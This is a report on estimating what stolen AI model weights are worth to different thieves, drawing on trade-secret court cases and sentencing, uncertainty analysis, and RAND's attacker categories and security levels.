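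Adding the $50 million in avoided cost to the whole year's profits of $120 million would give $170 million, but this counts the $50 million twice, because the profits already include what the thief saved. Federal law guards against this kind of error by allowing damages for unjust enrichment only where the rest of the award doesn't already cover it, according to *Second Circuit Narrows Defend Trade Secrets Act Remedies* (Drab and Peschel, 2023).

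### Motorola v. Hytera

Motorola makes digital two-way radios for governments and emergency services. In 2006 its Chinese competitor Hytera was struggling to develop comparable radios and decided to steal Motorola's secrets and code, according to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case. Hytera's goal was to "leapfrog Motorola", and its chief executive recruited a Motorola engineer in Malaysia with an offer of 600,000 shares.

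The jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, including Hytera's profits and $73.6 million for the research costs Hytera had avoided. The trial judge removed the $73.6 million as a double recovery, along with the punitive damages based on it, which were twice as large. This reduced the award to $544 million, which IP Update divides into $136 million for copyright and $408 million for trade secrets.

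The $73.6 million Hytera saved on research therefore added $221 million to the award before the judge removed it. If Motorola had claimed Hytera's profits only for the head-start period, it could have added the avoided research costs without double counting, as in the example above.

In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit upheld the trade-secret award but reduced the copyright damages, because Motorola hadn't proved a copyright violation inside the United States and so couldn't collect them on foreign sales. That limit is irrelevant to an estimate of the theft's value, since Hytera gained from radios sold abroad whichever law applied.

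Hytera also had to pay royalties on later sales. It argued that its newer H-Series radios were a redesign, but in August 2025 the trial court found them substantially the same product and held the company in contempt. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) requires Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Similarly, if a rival trains a successor from stolen weights, some of the successor's value comes from the theft, but that share is hard to determine once the rival has added its own work.

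### Whose development cost?

The Seventh Circuit had approved avoided costs in an earlier case, in which the health-software company Epic Systems sued Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology company. Epic presented evidence of what it would cost to research and develop the stolen material. TCS's expert said the figure should be 30% to 40% lower because labour was cheaper where TCS worked. According to the ABA's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026), the court relied on this evidence in awarding $140 million. If it applied the expert's discount in full, the undiscounted cost was between $200 million and $233 million.

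This is the same adjustment that turns an owner's spending into a particular rival's replacement cost. For AI, it can raise or lower the estimate, since a Chinese developer may pay less than an American one for engineers but more for chips.

The jury had also given Epic $100 million for other uses TCS might have made of the material. The courts rejected that part for lack of proof.

### Syntel v. TriZetto

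TriZetto sells software to health insurers. Syntel, a technology services company and former TriZetto subcontractor, used TriZetto's secrets to compete for work on that software. Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023) reports that a jury found Syntel had misappropriated 104 secrets and awarded TriZetto $284,855,192 for the development costs Syntel had avoided. TriZetto's lost profits were only about $8.5 million. Under New York law, the jury also set a reasonable royalty of $142 million, exactly half of the avoided costs.

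In May 2023 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that Syntel was liable but threw out the $285 million. Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Rules on Trade Secret Specificity and Unjust Enrichment* (2023) describes the ruling as barring avoided costs on top of lost profits unless the theft also harmed the owner in some other way. TriZetto still had its secrets and was making money from them. Syntel hadn't published them, and a court order prevented it from using them again. The judges therefore saw no loss in the secrets' value that would justify the $285 million as compensation.

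At a second trial, TriZetto won $70 million, about a quarter of the original sum, for lost profits. These included price erosion, the income an owner loses when a thief's competition forces it to charge less. The trial court accepted the calculation method in April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can recover avoided costs as damages. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?* notes that the Fifth and Seventh Circuits still allow it, so an owner's award may depend on where it sues.

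The Second Circuit's rule is a reasonable limit on compensation but a bad way to estimate what a thief gained. Suppose a rival secretly copies a model's weights and saves $500 million. If the owner keeps selling the model as before, the Second Circuit might award nothing for those avoided costs. If the thief posted the weights online instead, the owner would have a much stronger claim to avoided costs, even though the thief might have gained almost nothing.

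### Loss in criminal sentencing

In criminal cases, federal judges start from advisory sentencing guidelines. For trade-secret theft, the guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, based on the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. A judge can estimate the loss from the cost of developing the information or from the fall in its value. The judge uses the thief's gain instead only if there was a loss that can't reasonably be determined.

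The choice of method can change the recommended sentence by years. When Linwei Ding's case came up for sentencing in September 2026, the recommended range for a first offender who caused no loss was zero to six months, before other adjustments. A loss of just over $550,000 raised it to 33 to 41 months, and one of just over $25 million to 78 to 97 months. The estimate can be rough, because every loss between $25 million and $65 million leads to the same range.

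Development cost appeals to prosecutors because they don't have to show what the thief did with the information. In a case about hacked American military data, the Justice Department based the loss on the cost of developing technical orders, the military's instructions for operating and maintaining equipment. The defendant had an expert challenge an Air Force colonel's model of that cost. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison, and the defendant asked for 30.

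Prosecutors also stressed research spending in the case of Yihao Pu, who took trading secrets from two financial firms. The Justice Department's *Pu sentencing memo* argues for a sentence between 87 and 108 months. An appeals court later ordered a new sentencing because the evidence didn't show that Pu had intended to cause a loss as large as the development cost. Copying a secret doesn't by itself cause its owner to lose the amount spent developing it.

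### The Ding case

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. By the government's count, he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account between spring 2022 and spring 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips in a supercomputer (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). While still at Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

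The January 2026 verdict against Ding covered seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria thought Ding had eventually developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but not an intent to give it secrets.

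The defence then argued that the theft had cost Google nothing. It proposed three months of home confinement and no restitution, based on a sentencing range of zero to six months. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers cited the judge's own finding that he had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. They also attacked what they called the government's "intended-loss theory".

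On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

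Restitution repays losses that a victim can prove, so the $190,000 does not measure the value of Google's secrets. Restitution was similarly small in the cases of Anthony Levandowski, who took files on Google's self-driving cars (Justice Department, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), and Chenguang Gong, who took technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade missiles (Justice Department, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

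| Defendant | Stolen material | Prison sentence | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | AI chips and supercomputing | 1 year minus a day | Nearly $190,000 |
| Levandowski | Self-driving cars | 18 months | $756,499 |
| Gong | Missile detection and evasion | 46 months | $77,408 |

Gong's restitution was the smallest of the three, although his files could have been the most useful to a foreign military.

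Ding probably gained almost nothing, because he had no working company and apparently couldn't build one. The same documents might have been worth a great deal to an established chip designer with hundreds of engineers. An estimate made in 2023, before anyone knew what Ding would do, would have had to consider both possibilities, whereas a court sentencing him in 2026 mainly had to consider what he had done and intended.

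### Using legal methods for AI security

The legal rules about causation transfer best to valuing stolen AI. An owner has to connect each dollar it claims to the stolen secret, and a head-start limit excludes what the thief would have earned lawfully anyway. Anyone estimating what stolen AI is worth to a rival can apply the same test to each claimed benefit.

Courts' methods for valuing stolen technology work much less well when the thief isn't a business. Suppose an intelligence service steals a model, sells nothing and uses it to read another country's military plans. The owner has lost no sales and the thief has made no profit. Avoided cost gives a figure only if the service would otherwise have built the model. To set a reasonable royalty, a court would have to imagine a licence that the owner would probably have refused at any price and that export controls might have made illegal.

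Courts can also assume that the harm will stop. The order against Syntel protected the future value of TriZetto's secrets, but an American court can't make a foreign intelligence service delete stolen weights. So an estimate for AI security has to include everything the service might do with the weights until they become obsolete.

Courts also need a different standard of proof from developers. The court was fair to TCS when it rejected Epic's claim for unproven uses, since a defendant shouldn't pay for something nobody has shown it did. But a developer deciding how well to protect a model has to consider uses that nobody can prove, because the theft hasn't happened yet. If a military use has a 10% chance of occurring and would do $1 billion of damage, a court might award nothing for it, while a government planning its defences should count it as an expected loss of $100 million.

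Courts are also slow. The Seventh Circuit decided Motorola's case 17 years after Hytera first approached the engineer in Malaysia. A stolen AI model can lose most of its replacement value within two years, so a developer can't wait for courts to decide a comparable case before deciding what to protect.

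## How are the estimates combined, and how uncertain is the result?

A developer deciding how well to protect a model needs to estimate its value to a thief before anyone steals it. The estimate should list separately the computing the thief would save, the months of the developer's lead the theft would erase, and the abilities the thief would gain, because adding them would count some gains twice.

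### The procedure

1. Name the asset, the thief and the date of the theft.
2. Describe what the thief would do without the asset, such as building an equivalent, distilling one, using a free model or giving up.
3. Estimate the computing the thief would otherwise have paid for, using the prices and methods available to it on that date.
4. Estimate the thief's lag and subtract the time to deploy the asset.
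5. List what the thief could do with the asset that it couldn't do with its best alternative.
6. Limit each gain to what the thief's chips and staff can support, and to the period before the asset loses its advantage.
7. Report a range for each measure and label every assumption.

Step 2 affects everything after it. An analyst who starts from the owner's spending instead will give every thief the same answer.

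### One model, three thieves

Suppose somebody steals a developer's model six months after its training ended. The model has five trillion weights, its final training run cost $500 million, and it scores 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with that score in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

The first possible thief is a leading rival firm whose best model scores 169, the previous record. It has 600,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI estimates for the smallest of five leading American developers at the end of 2025. The second is a state that has 2,000 suitable chips and wants the model for spying. The third is a criminal group that can rent 24 chips and wants to break into companies.

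In the table, (A) marks an assumption.

| Input | Rival firm | State | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without the theft | Finish its own equivalent (A) | Use the best free model (A) | Use the best free model (A) |
| Development cost avoided, at the owner's prices and methods | $1.25 billion (A) | None | None |
| Improvement in methods since training | 1.73-fold (A) | Not relevant | Not relevant |
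| Share of the cost the thief hasn't yet spent | 50% (A) | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Lag | 4.3 months (A) | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Time to deploy | 1 month (A) | 3 months (A) | 3 months (A) |
| Chips needed | 10,000 (A) | 1,000 (A) | 18 if compression works (A) |
| Research speed-up, stolen model and own model | 1.5 and 1.4 (A) | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Attempted break-ins per month | None (A) | 40 (A) | 10 (A) |
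| Success rate, stolen model and free model | Not relevant | 30% and 10% (A) | 30% and 10% (A) |

The $1.25 billion is the earlier estimate for a follower that still plans to train a successor. Methods that improve threefold a year improve 1.73-fold in six months, and the example assumes chip prices stay level. The firm has already half-built its own equivalent and can't recover that spending, so the theft saves it $1.25 billion ÷ 1.73 × 50%, or about $360 million.

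The firm's lag is five index points, or about four months at 14 points a year. The lag for the state and the group is six to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail on Epoch AI's cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag on its 70 narrow hacking tasks, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

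The success rates are invented, but free models can do some of this work. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and used them to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. A thief would therefore gain little from using a stolen model against Firefox in this way, but might gain a lot if the model also worked against Chrome.

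| Thief | Computing saved | Months erased | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firm | $360 million ($110 million to $1.2 billion) | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.0) | 10 days of extra research progress (5 to 15) |
| State | None | 3.5 (1 to 4) | 28 more break-ins (8 to 32) |
| Criminal group, if compression works | None | 3.5 (1 to 4) | 7 more break-ins (2 to 8) |
| Criminal group, if compression fails | None | None | None |

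The range for computing assumes that each of its three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. The other ranges vary only the lag, from three to seven index points for the firm and from four to seven months for the rest.

### Why dollars and abilities rank the thieves differently

The firm's theft is worth the most in dollars but adds the fewest abilities, unless the group's compression fails, in which case the group gains the fewest. Avoided cost is high when a thief could and would have built the model itself, but such a thief already has good models and would soon have had this one anyway. The state gains more abilities than the firm because what it would have without the theft is worse.

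Even for the firm, the dollar value is a poor guide to how much time the theft erases. At $2 per chip-hour, $360 million buys 180 million chip-hours, which the firm's chips could supply in about 13 days. But the theft erases 3.3 months, because developing a model also involves waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to train.

Putting a price on break-ins doesn't solve the problem, because the value of a break-in to a state depends on what it reveals. If each break-in is worth $200,000 to the criminals, the group's seven are worth $1.4 million. At the same price, the state's 28 would be worth $5.6 million. That is far too low if one of them reveals a neighbour's military plans, and far too high if none reveals anything useful.

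### How errors combine

When an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, the errors multiply too, but they usually cancel to some extent. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of two either way, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3:

*combined factor = 2^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 2^1.73 ≈ 3.3*

The calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and assumes that errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve. If each factor-of-two range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so does the combined range. Dividing and multiplying $360 million by 3.3 gives the table's range of $110 million to $1.2 billion.

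Multiplying the three worst cases together would give a factor of eight either way, or $45 million to $2.9 billion. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all three are unlikely to reach their limits in the same direction at once. It is right only if the errors always move together. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the factor is about 5.5.

Many of the inputs depend on how many chips the rival has. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that a developer with less computing power finds it harder to run experiments, train large models and serve many users. A rival with more chips therefore tends to have a shorter lag, can make fuller use of a stolen model and could rebuild it sooner.

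These links can make the total less uncertain than its parts. The Chinese company in the earlier example had 4,000 of the 10,000 chips it needed, a lag of 6.9 months and a two-month deployment, so it gained 40% × (6.9 − 2) = 2.0 equivalent months of full use. If it turned out to have 8,000 chips and nothing else changed, it would gain 80% × (6.9 − 2) = 3.9 months. But if the extra chips had also cut its lag to 4.5 months, it would still gain 80% × (4.5 − 2) = 2.0 months.

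A simulation that draws each input separately will produce many unlikely rivals, such as one with a huge number of chips and a very long lag. It's better to draw the number of chips first, then choose a lag and a deployment time that suit a rival of that size.

### Which input matters most?

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. For the firm, the result below is the computing saved, and for the state and the group it is the number of extra break-ins. All the ranges are assumptions, though some draw on published figures.

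| Thief and central result | Input changed | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, $360 million | Share not yet spent | 0% to 100% | $0 to $720 million |
| | Development cost avoided | $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion | $180 million to $720 million |
| | Yearly improvement in methods | 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold | $250 million to $470 million |
| State, 28 break-ins | Lag | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 32 |
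| | Free model's success rate | 20% to 5% | 14 to 35 |
| | Time to deploy | 4 to 2 months | 20 to 36 |
| | Chips available | 500 to 2,000 | 14 to 28 |
| Group, 7 break-ins | Whether compression works | No or yes | 0 to 7 |
| | Lag | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 8 |
| | Free model's success rate | 20% to 5% | 4 to 9 |

For the firm, the most important input is how far it has got with its own model. If it has already finished an equivalent model, the theft saves it no computing, and the other two inputs don't matter. Multiplying and dividing $360 million by 3.3 gives a range that excludes zero, so an analyst who thinks the firm may already have finished should report the chance of that separately.

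The state's gain depends most on how soon an equally good free model appears. The state already has twice as many chips as it needs, so more would make no difference. The group's gain depends most on whether it can run the model.

The test changes one input at a time, but linked inputs usually change together. A better free model, for example, would shorten the lag and have a higher success rate. With a four-month lag and a 20% success rate, the state's gain falls to four break-ins, which is lower than any result in the table.

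### Comparing the value with attackers' budgets

RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they put into one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and industrial spies | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
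| 4. Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Category 3 also includes insiders, who may have much less money but much better access.

The firm's $360 million is 36 times the $10 million category 4 budget. The state saves no money, so the cost of each extra break-in is a more useful figure. For a $10 million operation, that is about $360,000, which many governments would probably pay for good intelligence. If compression has only a 50% chance of working, the criminals' expected gain falls from $1.4 million to $0.7 million. That is less than the $1 million category 3 budget, so an operation that spent the whole budget would lose money on average, even if the theft were certain to succeed.

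The budgets are ceilings that define the categories. They are not estimates of what it costs to steal a particular model, which also depends on its defences. A value above the cost of an attack gives a thief a motive, but it doesn't make the theft likely. A thief should compare the cost with:

*expected gain = chance of success × theft value − expected penalties*

If the firm has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain before penalties is $36 million, well above a cost of $10 million. With a 2% chance, it is $7 million, so the attempt isn't worth making. Penalties could easily remove the motive too, since a judgment like the $765 million a jury first awarded Motorola would cost the firm twice what it saved. Many companies also wouldn't steal from a competitor even if they expected to gain from it.

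A value below the budget doesn't guarantee safety either. RAND points out that states reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack can cost them far less than the total they have spent. If a state buys a browser exploit for $500,000 and uses it in ten operations, the exploit costs only $50,000 per operation. Some attacks are very cheap even without reuse. In April 2025, Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important methods from an American company.

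Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Even if a developer has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts succeeds. Real attempts probably aren't fully independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the leading states can each run more than 100 category 4 operations a year.

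The number of interested thieves also changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and methods improve, more of them find it worth acquiring. Lower running costs attract thieves who couldn't have used stolen weights before, but cheaper training gives stronger rivals less reason to steal them.

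### Sorting assets into protection levels

RAND matches each attacker category with a security level that should probably stop it, although RAND is more cautious about level 5. A developer can choose a level by identifying the most capable attacker who would find the asset worth the effort of stealing. It is safer to base this choice on the upper end of the value range, because nobody can take back stolen weights.

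| Hypothetical asset | Range of theft value | Strongest interested thief | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired model, worse than free ones | Close to nothing | Amateur | 1 |
| Code for a tool that competitors have matched | $0 to $1.5 million | Industrial spy | 3 |
| Released frontier model | $110 million to $1.2 billion for a firm, 8 to 32 break-ins for a state | State hackers | 4 |
| Unreleased model that speeds up research | 0 to 16 months of progress for a strong rival | Most capable states | 5 |

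The estimate only has to be precise enough to choose a level. Budgets rise 10-fold or 100-fold between most levels, so a factor of 3.3 often doesn't change the choice. If the two ends of the range point to different levels, a developer can pay for a better estimate or use the higher level in the meantime. For the research model, even a small chance of giving a rival 16 months of progress could justify level 5.

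Weights and methods can have different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that uses level 4 for its weights but level 2 for its methods because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

Actual protection may be much lower than such a table suggests. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* quotes Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, which described the model as having "been aligned with RAND SL2". Level 2 is meant to stop attackers with budgets of up to $10,000. That describes one older model, and Google may protect newer ones better.

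### How often to revise the ranking

Replacement cost alone would rarely change an asset's level. At the earlier rate of 4.2-fold a year, it takes about 19 months to fall tenfold. The other measures change much faster. If nobody steals the example model for 3.5 months, the state's lag falls to three months. The state needs that long to deploy the model, so its gain from the theft disappears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* forecasts that any frontier capability will be widely available in less than a year.

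New releases can change the ranking in days. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 points, three points, or 2.6 months, behind the leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 17 days later and scored 174. That left Gemini 4 Argon eight points, or 6.9 months, behind, and Google would have gained much more from a theft. A developer should review the ranking about every three months, and again whenever a rival or an open-weight developer releases a much better model.

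Strong protection takes longer to arrange than that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need level 4 or 5 to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if they won't finish for years. By then the models that justified the work will be obsolete, so it makes more sense to build secure facilities for a series of future models and use the ranking to decide which models to put in them.

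### Asking experts

Analysts have to ask experts about inputs that nobody has measured, such as how long a particular state would take to deploy a stolen model. Security researchers already consult experts about attacks. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to rate how feasible each method of attack was. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about methods of theft. Dean used anonymous polls of security professionals, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

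None of these exercises estimated the value of what the thief would gain. A security expert may know a lot about break-ins but little about how quickly a rival could train an equivalent model. It's better to ask chip engineers about deployment and AI researchers about rediscovery, and to get each person's low, middle and high estimates before they hear anyone else's.

Averaging the experts' answers before calculating the gain can give a wrong result. Suppose the lag is 6.5 months, and one expert thinks the state needs one month to deploy the model while another thinks it needs nine. Their average of five months leaves a gain of 1.5 months. But the gain is 5.5 months if the first expert is right and zero if the second is, so giving them equal weight makes the expected gain 2.75 months, nearly twice as much. The analyst should also report the disagreement, since neither expert expects a gain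 of 2.75 months.

### False precision and inflated values

The calculation for the firm gives $361 million, but reporting that figure would imply that the answer is known to the nearest million. It is more honest to report a range of $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion. Running a simulation 50,000 times removes only the random noise in the calculation. If the assumed ranges are wrong, the result will be wrong in the same way every time.

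Estimates in months can also look more precise than they are. Epoch AI recently changed how it calculates its index, and Bogaart and colleagues say this moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average, though the models themselves had not changed. At 14 points a year, one point is equivalent to almost a month of lag.

Owners often have reasons to choose a high figure. A large loss can support a claim for damages, a request for government protection or an argument for tighter controls on a competitor. The same owner may prefer a low figure when explaining a breach to shareholders or customers. Either figure may be honest, but the owner's incentives are a good reason to check it.

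Owners can show what they spent, but they usually know much less about what a rival would have had to spend. An outside analyst should therefore ask the owner for chip-hour totals and dated records of experiments, then estimate separately what the rival already knew and what it was already building.
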